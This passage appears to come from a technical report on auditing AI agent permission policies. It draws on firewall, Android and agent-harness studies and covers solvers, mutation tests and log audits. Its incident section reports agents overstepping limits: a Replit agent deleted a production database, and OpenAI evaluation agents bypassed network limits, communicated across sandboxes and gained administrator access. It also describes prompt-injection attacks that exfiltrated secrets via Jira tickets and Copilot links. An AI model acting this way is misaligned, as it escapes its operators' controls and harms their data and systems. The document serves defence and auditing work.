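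More complex rule sets had more kinds of error. For one of the two brands in the study, Wool measured complexity as

FC = (rules × network connections) + named objects,

where the objects are the machines and groups of machines that the rules refer to. For the other brand, FC was the length of the configuration file minus 50 lines of boilerplate. Across both brands,

number of errors ≈ 8 log₁₀(FC) − 10,

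so a rule set ten times as complex had about eight more kinds of error. A typical rule set of the first brand had an FC of 1,117, for which the formula predicts 14 errors, and the median was in fact 14. Wool's advice was to use several small firewalls instead of one large one.

Some of this relationship is nearly automatic, because a longer list of rules has more places where each error can occur. The relationship still matters to whoever checks the list. An agent connected to many tools, each with its own arguments and exceptions, also needs a long list.

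The 2009 study counted only errors in rules that administrators wrote themselves, and found them as common in newer versions of the firewall software as in older ones. An earlier study by Wool had found slightly fewer errors in newer versions, but many of the errors it counted depended on settings whose defaults the vendor had improved.

The companies in the sample had bought software to audit their firewalls, in some cases because they found the rules too complex to manage, so their rules may have been worse than average. Wool also didn't know what each company wanted its firewall to do. The study counted only clear violations of general good practice, so it would have missed a rule that looked reasonable but was wrong for the company using it.

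### Phone permissions that grow

Firewall studies examine rules at a single point in time, while *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem* (Wei, Gomez and colleagues) followed 1,703 versions of 237 popular Android apps over at least three years. At the time, developers listed the permissions an app needed, such as access to contacts or location, and users had to accept the whole list to install it.

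Developers added permissions 857 times and removed them 183 times. Changes in Android itself explained only 14 of the additions. About two thirds of the increases included at least one permission that Android classed as "dangerous", meaning it gave access to personal data or sensitive phone features.

An app that gains features may need more permissions, so an increase alone is weak evidence that it requests more than it needs. Wei and colleagues therefore also used a tool that compares the permissions an app requests with those its code uses. By this measure, 25.2% of the apps had unnecessary permissions from the start and kept them, and another 19.6% acquired some later. Only 11.6% started with unnecessary permissions and ended with none.

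The likely reason is that an app without a permission it needs fails in front of its users, while an app with a permission it doesn't need works normally. Someone configuring an agent faces the same consequences.

### What commercial agents offer

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agents in commercial or public use as of April 2026, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Devin, and counted how many offered each of five kinds of control.

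| Control | Agents that offer it |
|---|---|
| Scope settings, such as permitted folders or network access | 16 of 21 |
| Approval of individual actions while the agent runs | 15 of 21 |
| Policies that the user writes | 14 of 21 |
| Trust labels on data | 0 of 21 |
| Automatic checks of each action against the user's request | 0 of 21 |

None of the 21 agents gave users the labels that FIDES and similar designs depend on, so the proofs about information flow applied to almost nothing that people were using in April 2026, a month before Microsoft announced its experimental release.

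The other zero may depend on how narrowly Wang and colleagues defined the category. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes Claude Code as combining a model's assessment of actions with permission rules, which seems close to an automatic check of this kind.

The agents' defaults also differ widely. Aider, a coding agent, has no sandbox, so its commands run with the user's access to the machine. Codex runs in a container without network access. Wang and colleagues describe Aider's approach as convenient but prone to incidents and Codex's as safe but obstructive. Two operators who accept the defaults of different agents can therefore end up with opposite policies.

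Permissions tend to widen, whatever the starting point. A user who answers "always allow", or approves something for a whole session, adds to what the agent may do. Wang and colleagues found no agent that offered a principled way to narrow those permissions again. Users can often revoke a saved rule by hand, as Xia and colleagues did in OpenCode, but they have to remember that the rule exists. Wang and colleagues did not count how far permissions had widened, so there is no figure to compare with the 857 additions and 183 removals on Android.

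"Policies that the user writes" also covers both rules that an enforcement point applies and instructions that only the model applies. Claude Code and Cursor let users write instructions of the second kind, in ordinary language, in a project file. These instructions have the weakness that Fokou described in safety prompts. An agent with such a file counts as having a policy, even if no enforcement point applies it.

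Wang and colleagues conclude more from their counts than the counts support. They argue that companies independently settled on human decisions because experience showed these to be more reliable than automated checks. But companies may also use approval prompts because they are easy to build and move responsibility to the user. The survey shows which controls companies ship, which is weak evidence of which ones work.

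### Isolation and policy engines

*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Wei, 2026; not the Wei of the Android study) covers 70 publicly available agent projects, 67 of them open source. AI agents helped search the code, and human researchers made the final judgements. They rechecked 15 of the projects and initially agreed on 94% of the entries.

In 17% of the projects, the agent's tools ran directly on the host machine with no isolation. Another 45% ran them in a separate process, which gives partial protection. The remaining projects used stronger isolation, mostly containers, which restrict the files and network connections a program can reach.

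Every project that used containers for isolation also had a policy engine, a component that applies explicit rules to actions, compared with 23% of the other projects. Containers appeared in 31% of the 70 projects, so slightly under half of all the projects had a policy engine.

Containers and policies are often missing together. An agent that runs commands directly on its user's machine most needs a check on each command, but it is less likely to have one. The link does not show that containers lead developers to add policies, since a team that worries about security, or sells to large companies, may well build both.

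Wei recorded whether a policy engine was present, but we can infer little about the engine's rules from that. The mode-switch test of DeepSeek Harness also showed that a system can have a policy engine without every action reaching it.

The projects were weakest at keeping records. Forty percent had no log of security events, and 35% kept just simple text logs. Only 5% kept a log that would reveal later tampering. If an agent in a project with no such log of security events does something harmful, its operator may be unable to find out which rule allowed it, or even that it happened.

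### How practitioners decide

In most commercial agents, users set part of the policy by answering prompts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026, *Let the Agent Do It?*) interviewed 18 software practitioners about these decisions and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions.

In the survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee explained that the agent is no longer faster if they review every request, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said they approved everything under a three-hour deadline and tested the result afterwards.

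These are people's own accounts, and they probably pay less attention than they report. Salerno and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts. This is weak evidence of careless approval, because most of what a coding agent asks to do may deserve approval. Yan's experiment is better evidence, since it mixed unrequested actions with necessary ones and people still approved many of the unrequested ones.

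Practitioners do have firm views about what they would allow:

| Statement about permissions | Share of 107 who agreed |
|---|---|
| More likely to grant read-only access | 98.1% |
| More likely to grant access in an isolated environment | 82.2% |
| Less likely to grant a request that doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
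| Would never grant full administrator rights | 56.1% |

Read-only access can expose secrets, though almost everyone regards it as low-risk. Someone who gives an agent read-only access to a project folder also gives it any passwords saved there, which may break their own rule about sensitive data. What the agent can do with those passwords depends on its other permissions, and a prompt about one action doesn't show what the permissions allow in combination.

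Some interviewees described agents that stayed within their permissions and still did something unwanted. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another granted full permission and found extra files and an edited project description. Both users had expected their request to limit what the agent did, but the software enforced only the broader permission.

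After a third interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking and kept working. The interviewee thought the agent had found a way around the refusals but couldn't tell whether the new approach respected them. Refusing a tool call blocks only that call. If the user meant "don't use my passwords at all", someone has to turn that into a rule covering every route to the passwords. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one call and setting a broader rule.

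The participants were volunteers, and people with strong opinions about permissions may have been more willing to take part. More than half work in Sweden or Brazil, and all work with software. A mail agent's user may be less able than they are to judge a permission request. That user has also already granted access to email, which most participants say they would refuse.

### What failed in reported incidents

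Incident reports show which part of the protection failed. The table covers four incidents described in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* and one at Replit described by Wang and colleagues.

| Incident | Check that existed | Did it run? | Why the action went through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 2025 | Human approval for many shell commands | Not for this command | The list of exempt commands included it |
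| Replit Agent, 2025 | A sandbox | Apparently | Its settings allowed changes to live data |
| Cursor, 2025 | Human approval | No | The developer had turned it off |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2024 | None on the agent's searches | No | Copilot acted without asking the user |
| OpenAI's internal evaluations, 2026 | A limit on direct network connections | Yes, on direct connections | A permitted service passed requests on |

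Claude Code and Replit had rules that were too broad. Claude Code's exemption for a network diagnostic tool let the agent leak keys stored in a project without asking anyone. Weichselbaum and colleagues found the same fault in lists of domains, where an entry that looked harmless could allow more than the list's author intended. Removing the command from Claude Code's list closes only that route. A more thorough repair would limit which commands and arguments the agent may use for its current task, and someone would have to write those limits.

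In July 2025, an agent at Replit deleted a live production database during a development task. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a sandbox configuration that gave the agent write access to production resources. A prompt asking the agent to be careful would have left that access in place, but removing it during development would have prevented the deletion regardless of how the model behaved.

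In the **Cursor** case, the developer had switched off the approval step, either for the connection to Jira, a work-tracking system, or for everything. A malicious Jira ticket could then cause the agent to send out the project's secrets or personal files such as cloud credentials. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes restricting the agent to the project it is working on. This would protect credentials stored elsewhere on the machine, but the project's own secrets are inside the permitted folder, so protecting them also requires a rule about what data the agent may send out.

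The product's designer shares responsibility with the developer, because the product offered a setting that removed the check. The practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study explain why people want such a setting. Designers should expect some users to turn off a check that interrupts them every few seconds.

Microsoft 365 Copilot needed to ask users before searching their private data, but it didn't. A message with hidden instructions could make it search that data and put what it found into a link, which sent the data to the attacker when the user clicked. The proposed defences are to inspect links for hidden data and to require approval whenever the agent reads something sensitive. An assistant that summarises mail reads sensitive text all day, so requiring approval would give its user too many prompts. It is also impossible to list every safe web address in advance, so *Agent Security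 is a Systems Problem* regards both defences as incomplete.

In OpenAI's evaluations, agents got around the limit on direct connections by having the shared package service forward their requests. This failure is harder to classify. It can equally be described as a missing check, because nothing examined the forwarded requests, or as a rule that was too wide, because the list of permitted services included one that did more than fetch packages. Under the first description, the repair is to check what the service sends out; under the second, it is to replace the service with one that can only deliver approved packages.

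The same service also had storage that agents in separate sandboxes could write to, which let them communicate even though the sandboxes were supposed to isolate them. The agents then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI had disabled some of the models' safeguards for this work, and no outside attacker was directing the agents. A restriction that fails when an agent looks for a way around it is therefore too weak, even if the agent never reads a malicious email.

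Classifying incidents takes judgement, so a tally of causes across incident reports would depend heavily on who did the classifying. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, for example, lists two violated security principles for Cursor in its summary table but four in its description of the same case.

### Counts without a denominator

Incident reports can't establish how often agents with a given kind of policy cause harm, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble or how many failures went unnoticed. The reports are also a narrow selection. Ten of the eleven attacks in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* come from one security researcher's blog, which is also listed among the paper's author affiliations. These attacks show what a skilled person could find in well-known products, but not whether attackers used the same flaws against anyone. A product may be missing from the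 list only because the researcher hadn't examined it.

Surveys have a denominator, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Wei looked at the settings of particular deployments, and an operator can set the same control well or badly. Wang and colleagues counted the controls that products offer, and Wei counted the components in the products' code.

The web study came closer, because Weichselbaum and colleagues collected the policies that site owners had written and tested each one for weaknesses. Researchers could try the same with agents' permission files, but they would have more trouble deciding what counts as a weakness. No site owner wants a stranger's script to run, so the same test suited all 26,011 policies. A sales team needs a rule that lets its mail agent write to outside addresses, but the same rule would be a mistake in a personnel department. Wool had this problem with firewalls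 and could count only the rules that would be wrong almost anywhere, because a reviewer can't identify the other mistakes without knowing what the operator wanted.

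## How a policy can be audited

An audit compares the actions a policy permits with the actions its owner meant to permit. Reading the rules is unreliable, because a short rule can permit thousands of actions and two rules can interact. Auditors can use solvers, counts of excess permissions, deliberately broken rules and logs to find mistakes that a reader would miss. To judge the results, someone must decide independently of the policy which actions it should allow.

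The mail agent is small enough to audit completely. Suppose its user has 30 colleagues, including the manager, and 10 contacts outside the company. The agent handles two classes of data, routine and confidential. A send pairs one recipient with one class of data, which gives

(30 + 10) × 2 = 80 possible sends.

The user wants the project summary sent to the manager, who may see both classes, so 2 sends match the user's intent. Policy A permits all 80 sends. Policy B permits sends to any colleague, which gives 30 × 2 = 60. Policy C permits sends only to recipients the user named, which gives 2.

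### Comparing two policies with a solver

An SMT solver is a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. It either finds some, proves that none exist, or runs out of time. To compare policies P and Q, an auditor translates each one into a formula that is true for exactly the requests it allows, and gives the solver two questions:

F₁ = P ∧ ¬Q (does P allow anything that Q refuses?)

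F₂ = ¬P ∧ Q (does Q allow anything that P refuses?)

| F₁ has a solution | F₂ has a solution | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The policies allow the same requests |
| Yes | No | P is more permissive |
| No | Yes | Q is more permissive |
| Yes | Yes | Each allows something the other refuses |

With B as P and C as Q, a solution to F₁ must have a recipient who is a colleague but not the manager. The solver might return a confidential message to an unrelated colleague, which shows the reviewer something that B allows and C does not. F₂ has no solution, so B is more permissive than C. If the user had also named a client, F₂ would have a solution too, because C would allow the client and B would not.

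Trying all 80 sends would give the same answer here, but real policies contain wildcards and text patterns that match an unlimited number of requests. A solver can check all of them at once.

Amazon has used this method on its customers' cloud policies for years. Its tool Zelkova translates an access policy into formulas and can determine, for example, whether the policy opens a storage folder to the public. The designers of Cedar, Amazon's newer policy language, left out features such as loops so that a solver could analyse policies written in it. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to translate an agent's instructions into Cedar, then runs Cedar's analyser to find policies that conflict or have no effect.

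*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) compared 546 pairs of Amazon cloud policies, each an original and an altered version. The altered version was more permissive in 302 pairs, less permissive in 48 and equivalent in 126. In 44 pairs, each policy allowed something the other refused, and the solver timed out on the other 26.

Language models are a poor substitute for this kind of analysis. When Vatsa and colleagues asked reasoning models whether a policy would allow each of 20 requests, half of which it should allow, the models were right only 59% to 68% of the time. The same models explained the policies fluently, so a reviewer who asks for an explanation may get a convincing one that is wrong about particular requests.

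A solver's answer can also be hard to use, because it may give only one example when the reviewer wants to know everything that changed. Vatsa and colleagues' tool, PolicySummarizer, computes an exact text pattern for the whole difference and has a language model shorten it. In one case, where a musician wants to publish only certain songs and lyrics, the exact pattern for what the policy allows is over 4,000 characters long, and the shortened version fits on one line. In a user study, the tool raised people's accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change from 39% to 93%.

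The tool checks each shortened pattern against the exact one and returns the exact one if they differ by more than the user allows. A pattern that is 99% right may still omit the one confidential folder a reviewer cares about, so security reviewers should require an exact match.

### Checking that an update only narrows

Progent, whose policies change during a task, uses a solver to decide which changes need approval. The question is whether

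new policy ∧ ¬old policy

has a solution. In Shi and colleagues' example, restricting Slack messages to alice leaves the formula with no solution, whereas any call to a newly added email tool would be one.

Some updates remove one permission and add another. Replacing alice with bob as an allowed recipient leaves the policy the same size but lets the agent write to someone new. Shi and colleagues' informal definition is ambiguous about such updates. Under it, an update is an expansion if the set of allowed calls becomes strictly larger and a narrowing otherwise, but a narrowing must also admit only calls the old policy admitted. This replacement meets neither condition. Their guarantee that permissions never grow without approval requires the system to treat any update that allows a new call as an expansion.

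The check compares the new policy only with the old one. Narrowing policy A to policy B therefore passes the check, even though B still permits 58 sends the user did not intend.

Narrowing a policy can also break legitimate work. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a language for authorising agents' actions, tests whether required workflows survive a policy revision. Its test cases include two operations in either order, as one batch and as separate calls. Checks on individual requests missed lost workflows, and so did a single successful run. An auditor should therefore confirm that the mail agent can still look up the manager and then send the summary, as well as do each alone.

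### Rules that cannot work

Some rules are wrong whatever their author intended, because they can never work. Yu and colleagues' compiler, NOMOS, checks for such rules. A language model proposes rules from a company's written policy, each tying a condition to the tools it restricts. For each condition, people have listed in advance which tools can satisfy it and which arguments it reads. Ordinary code then compares each rule with those lists and with the tools' published descriptions, so the check needs neither a solver nor another language model.

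In a simulated shop, the written policy required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The model proposed a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. This included the two lookups that perform authentication, so the agent could never have used any tool. NOMOS detected the circular dependency and exempted the two lookups.

It also catches conditions that no available tool can satisfy, rules that refer to an argument their tool doesn't have, and requirements to ask for confirmation before merely looking something up. Yu and colleagues found structural defects of these kinds in 29 of 79 proposed rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for the shop. In a separate run with all the checks turned off, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could not work. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes, and one of its rules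 would have refused every airline call.

A rule that cannot work may block nothing. When Yu and colleagues adapted NOMOS to AgentDojo, one prohibition never took effect because it relied on a missing argument. On the Slack tasks, attacks led to a harmful call in 15 of 105 runs with the faulty rule and in none after the compiler substituted a broader one. The broader rule also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%, because many of those tasks involved names or addresses that the user had not given.

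The checks examine one rule at a time, apart from a test for contradictory requirements, so two rules can each pass and still block the tool that the other needs. The checks also cannot establish that a rule has the meaning intended in the written policy. Policy B would pass every check, since the mail tool has a recipient argument and the rule reads it.

### How much too much

A solver can report that B is more permissive than the user intended, but it would report the same about A. Measures of excess permission add the size of the difference. If P is the set of sends a policy permits and I the set the user intended, the auditor needs two counts:

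excess = |P \ I| (permitted but not intended)

shortfall = |I \ P| (intended but refused)

A single score can combine them. Vatsa and colleagues use the Jaccard similarity, which divides what two sets share by everything in either:

J = |P ∩ I| / |P ∪ I|

They use it to compare a policy with its summary, but it works equally well for comparing a policy with an intention.

| Policy | Permitted | Excess | Shortfall | J |
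|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 78 | 0 | 0.025 |
| B | 60 | 58 | 0 | 0.033 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, with the wrong address for the manager | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The last row shows why an auditor has to compare the sets and not just their sizes. If the agent takes the manager's address from a forged email signature, C permits two sends, as many as the user intended, but both are wrong.

The counts can also mislead because every mistake counts the same. Moving from A to B cuts the excess by only about a quarter, from 78 to 58, although it stops every leak outside the company. An auditor can give worse mistakes more weight. If sending confidential data to an outsider counts as 100 and any other unintended send as 1, A scores 10 × 100 + 68 = 1,068 and B scores 58. Someone has to choose the weights, and in a personnel department a confidential message to the wrong colleague might deserve 100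 as well.

Counting also requires a sensible list of possible requests. A rule that allows any address at the company's domain matches an enormous number of strings but only 30 real mailboxes. Vatsa and colleagues had to cap the length of the strings they counted, at 100 characters for Amazon policies. For an agent, counting the addresses in the company directory usually gives a more meaningful total.

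A policy that permits too much can matter even when a benchmark reports no successful attacks. NOMOS's rule for bank payments allows transfers to anyone the user has named or paid before. In 288 attacked runs, no money reached the attacker's account, so the attack success rate was zero. But in 8 of those runs, the agent responded to the attack by paying someone else from the account's history, for a total of $710. With a different model, this happened in 11 of 140 runs, and the payments totaled $41,250. The rule worked as written, but it allowed payments the user had not requested.

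### Breaking a rule on purpose

Many hosts test a policy by sending it sample requests and checking the decisions. Mutation testing checks whether those tests can catch mistakes. The auditor creates a mutant, which is a copy of the policy with a deliberate mistake, and runs the tests on it. If the tests still pass, they would also have missed that mistake in the real policy.

Treat policy C as correct, and A and B as mutants of it:

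| Test request | Intended decision | C | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send to the manager | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Send to an outside address | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | **Allow** |
| Send to a colleague the user didn't name | Refuse | Refuse | **Allow** | **Allow** |

The bold entries are wrong decisions. A test with the manager catches neither mutant, and adding an outside address catches only A. Adding the unnamed colleague catches both. A host that tested only the manager and an outside address could deploy policy B with every test passing.

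Tests that catch both mutants can still miss others. A mutant of C might also admit one particular colleague, perhaps someone the administrator added while testing and forgot to remove. A test with one randomly chosen unnamed colleague has a 1 in 29 chance of finding this. A solver would find it with one query if someone has written the intended rule as a formula. A solver can also identify mutants that behave exactly like the original, as 126 of Vatsa and colleagues' altered policies did. No test can catch those, so the auditor should leave them out of the score.

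*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) shows that a test suite made only of single actions can pass a policy that wrongly allows harmful combinations. The system it describes applies explicit rules to facts about an agent's tools and current task. It may allow an agent to read a database or update a project on GitHub, but refuse an update that would carry database records to an outside service. With all its rules, the system made the right decision in all 12 scenarios with a single action and all 8 with several. A version without the rules about combinations still got all 12 single actions right, but wrongly allowed 4 of the 8 combinations.

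Ravindran and Deochake warn that "determinism is not the same as correctness". A deterministic check can make the same wrong decision every time because of a wrong rule (for the mail agent, this could be policy B), a missing exception (a rule with no provision for clients) or an incomplete fact (a directory that still lists the previous manager). They also point out that they designed their 20 scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect score shows little more than that the software matches its specification. They recommend mutation tests and scenarios written by other people.

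Xu and Tao (2026), in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, measured how much an outsider adds to verification. They studied software that reconstructs a chat from messages that may arrive late, twice or out of order. A correct version passed their eleven checks and a version full of faults failed, which is the usual evidence that a test suite works. But when they removed only the code that detects duplicates, every check still passed, because a separate guard based on message numbers was discarding the duplicates in the tests.

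Xu and Tao added a check for this and froze the suite. Someone who had seen the titles of the checks but not their inputs then specified ten new faults, and the suite caught five. In three of the missed cases, no test input made the faulty code behave differently. In the other two, the fault corrupted the software's internal state, but no check could detect the corruption. After the researchers added five new inputs and kept the same pass conditions, the suite caught the five faults it had missed. They had designed the inputs with those faults in mind, so the suite might still miss others.

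A fault in a mail agent can go unnoticed in the same way. If the company's mail server also refuses outside addresses, a test that checks only for delivered messages will pass under policy A. The test also has to check the decision at the enforcement point.

Adding rules to the checker would have fixed only some of the misses in an audit by Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*. They checked whether agents' tools do what their descriptions promise, which is a different question from whether a policy matches its owner's intent, but testers of policies face the same obstacles. In a small artificial set of tools, they introduced faults automatically. Of the 229 that changed the tools' behaviour, 225 escaped the checker:

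| Why the fault escaped | Faults |
|---|---|
| No rule covered the behaviour | 119 |
| A rule covered it, but no test input triggered the fault | 86 |
| The checker crashed before it could decide | 20 |

Better test inputs might have caught the 86, and a more robust checker might have caught the 20. This was a harsh test in an artificial setting, so the 98% escape rate is weak evidence of how often a policy audit would fail. But it shows why an auditor who reports "no violations found" should also say how many deliberate faults the same tests caught.

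### What a log can reveal

A log records what the agent did under real conditions, including how it handled requests that nobody thought to test. The simplest way to audit a log is to look for unused permissions. Suppose the mail agent runs under policy B for a month and writes only to the manager, sending both classes of data. It has used 2 of its 60 permissions, and the auditor can ask whether it needs the other 58.

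An auditor cannot tell from the log which permissions the agent needs. The agent might need to write to the finance director only once a year, and a month's records would make that permission look unnecessary. A permission the agent has used can also be unnecessary. If a planted instruction led the agent to send a summary to an unrelated colleague, the log would show that permission in use, and an auditor who removed only unused permissions would keep it.

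Another kind of log audit checks for missing prerequisites, which are steps the policy requires before an action, such as identifying a customer before changing a booking. An agent can skip such a step and still reach the right result, so its successful runs need checking too. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) audited successful runs on simulated telephone support tasks and found that an agent without a safeguard passed 86.4% of the individual checks on whether it had followed the required procedure.

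The order of an agent's actions also matters. In telephone support, an agent should diagnose a fault before recommending a repair, then verify that the repair worked. Only 35.4% of the unguarded agent's successful support runs passed every check on procedure and order, although scoring by outcome alone would have given all of them full marks.

A log without errors is weak evidence of compliance, because many tools do not check the policy. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) gives the example of an airline tool that cancels any existing reservation and reports success, even if company policy forbids cancelling that type of ticket. Nothing in the log looks wrong, so the auditor has to compare the ticket type with the policy. It also helps to match each action to the enforcement point's decision, as Xia and colleagues did, because the action alone doesn't show whether it was checked.

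Developers can test a new rule on old logs before deploying it. Yu and colleagues replay recorded runs and count how often each rule would have refused a call in a run that ended well. A telephone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model had turned this into a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they make sense. The rule passed every structural check, but on replay it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs.

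Replay is good at finding rules that are too strict, because they interfere with work that went well, but it is much worse at finding rules that are too loose. Policy A would refuse nothing on replay and would look perfect. Replay can also leave a rule untested. One of NOMOS's airline rules went untested because no successful run had used the tool it restricted.

### When a log fits two policies

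Some organisations reconstruct a policy from its past decisions, a method called policy mining. The aim is to find a short set of rules that allows every request logged as allowed and none logged as denied. In *Generation, Not Selection*, Kumar, Sundaram and Sural (2026) had a language model propose the rules and discarded any proposal that allowed a request logged as denied, so the resulting policy could not contradict a logged denial, however bad the model's proposals were.

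A policy that a model infers from an access log can fit the log and still be too broad. In one simulated company with nine true rules, the model recovered eight exactly and proposed a broader rule in place of the ninth. The broader rule covered the same 54 allowed requests and none of the recorded denials, so nothing in the log distinguished it from the true rule. But it also allowed a request that the real policy denied and that the researchers had kept out of the log. In the same setting, a conventional mining method, filtered in the same way, wrongly allowed an average of 4.8% of such unseen denials over five runs.

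Suppose the mail agent's log contains two allowed sends, both to the manager, and several refused sends to outsiders. Policies B and C both fit this log, even though B has 58 unintended permissions. Only a record about an unnamed colleague would distinguish them. An auditor can create that record with a test, but has to know whether the right decision is to allow or refuse.

Kumar and colleagues found that meaningful names help when the log contains little data. In one run, the model recovered close approximations of all nine rules. When they replaced labels such as job titles with meaningless codes, it recovered only a third of them. The names gave the model clues about what a company would probably want. Guesses based on these clues are useful proposals, but a company may have an unusual rule for a good reason.

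### Where the right answers come from

All these methods compare the policy with a reference, and the comparison is only useful if the reference is right. A solver needs a second policy or a property to check, a count of excess permissions needs the set of intended actions, a test needs an expected decision, and an audit for missing prerequisites needs a list of required steps. NOMOS's structural checks come closest to an exception, because a rule that blocks its own prerequisite is wrong under almost any intention, but the repair still has to restore the meaning of the written policy.

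If the auditor derives the intended actions from the policy itself, the policy always passes. An auditor who concludes from policy B that the user wanted to allow all colleagues will count 60 permitted sends, 60 intended sends and no excess. The same error can occur less obviously when one language model writes both a policy and its tests.

Rules written independently can still share a mistake. Yu and colleagues wrote a separate set of reference rules by hand to measure violations. On the airline tasks, the reference rules matched all 228 refusals that the compiled rules would have made. But the airline's policy lets customers with a basic ticket upgrade their cabin, and both sets of rules refused any change to such a booking, so comparing them could not reveal the error. The researchers found four wrongly refused upgrades only after giving another language model the full written policy and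 checking its objections against the records.

That model was unreliable too. It disagreed with the reference rules 77 times in a sample of 160 actions, and according to the records, it was wrong in 30 of those cases. In three other cases, all in the shop tasks, the reference rules had missed a real violation. When the researchers added the two missing requirements, the measured violation rate with NOMOS's checks on rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the agent's behaviour had not changed.

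A written policy can also have more than one reasonable reading. The airline's policy required the customer's confirmation before a change, but it was unclear whether a single yes could cover three changes at once. If each change needs its own confirmation, 66.3% of the unguarded airline agent's changes broke the rules, compared with 36.8% if one confirmation covers the group. An auditor has to ask the airline which reading is correct, because analysing the software cannot resolve this.

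One objection to auditing is that anyone who can completely state a policy's intention could use that statement as the policy and wouldn't need an audit. Vatsa and colleagues raise a similar problem for policies that language models write. If the specification is complete, existing tools can compile it without a language model, and if it is ambiguous, nobody has a correct answer to check the model's output against.

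But a partial statement is enough to find many mistakes. "No confidential data may leave the company" is far from complete, but it rules out A. "Colleagues who aren't on the project must not receive the summary" rules out B as well. People often find it easier to judge particular cases than to write a general rule, so an administrator who couldn't write policy C may still know at once that an uninvolved colleague in accounts shouldn't receive a redundancy plan.

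Whoever supplies these statements should do so before reading the policy. Kang and colleagues used a similar procedure for their telephone support tasks. Two of them separately worked out the required steps and their order from the original policy and support manual, then resolved their differences. For a mail agent, the administrator and someone from personnel could each mark the same twenty sample sends as acceptable or unacceptable, and any disagreement would show where the company has not yet decided what its policy should be.

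### What an audit report should state

An audit applies to one policy, under conditions that can change the next day. Its report should let a later reader work out whether the result still holds. For the mail agent, it might contain:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Policy version | The exact text of policy C, with the versions of the harness and its plugins |
| Actions covered | Messages sent through the mail tool; calendar invitations and shared files not examined |
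| Source of labels | Manager's address from the company directory; confidentiality set by each file's owner |
| Exceptions | None; replies to clients need separate approval |
| Assumptions | The directory is correct, every send reaches the enforcement point, and someone else checks the content of the summary |
| Intended decisions | Twenty sample sends, marked by the administrator and a personnel officer before they saw the policy |
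| Results | 2 sends permitted and 2 intended, with no excess or shortfall; tests caught both mutants, A and B |

The entry for actions covered should describe what the tools do, which may differ from their descriptions. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that at least 5 of the 25 AgentDojo tools that change something did not behave as described. According to one description, a cancelled event will no longer appear in the calendar, but the event still shows up in listings and searches. In a test of *Agenra*, a tool registered with fewer effects than it had was able to delete data without declaring it, because the monitor relied on the registration.

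The source of the labels matters because the same rules can give different results with different facts. Ravindran and Deochake's rules for admitting tools gave the correct decision for only half of 16 tools when applied to the tools' own descriptions, but for 88% when applied to records of what the tools did when run. Adding source code analysis lowered this to 81%, because it revealed powerful functions in harmless tools as well as malicious ones, and the rules rejected two of the harmless tools.

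Assumptions are the easiest part of a report to overlook, as the certification of Windows 2000 shows. Common Criteria is an international scheme in which laboratories evaluate a product's security against written requirements. In October 2002, Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate at level EAL4, on a scale from 1 to 7. The level describes how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product, but many buyers could have mistaken it for a measure of how well it would resist attack.

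The security requirements came from the Controlled Access Protection Profile. It assumed a well-managed community of non-hostile users and called for protection against accidental or casual attempts to break in. It also assumed that any connected computers were under the same management and security policy. An office computer connected to the internet did not meet those conditions. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The certificate did not cover that kind of attack, but a buyer had to read the profile's assumptions to know this.

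An auditor of a mail agent could make the same mistake by assuming that everyone who writes to the mailbox is trustworthy. A finding of no excess might then hold only until someone sent a message with a forged signature.
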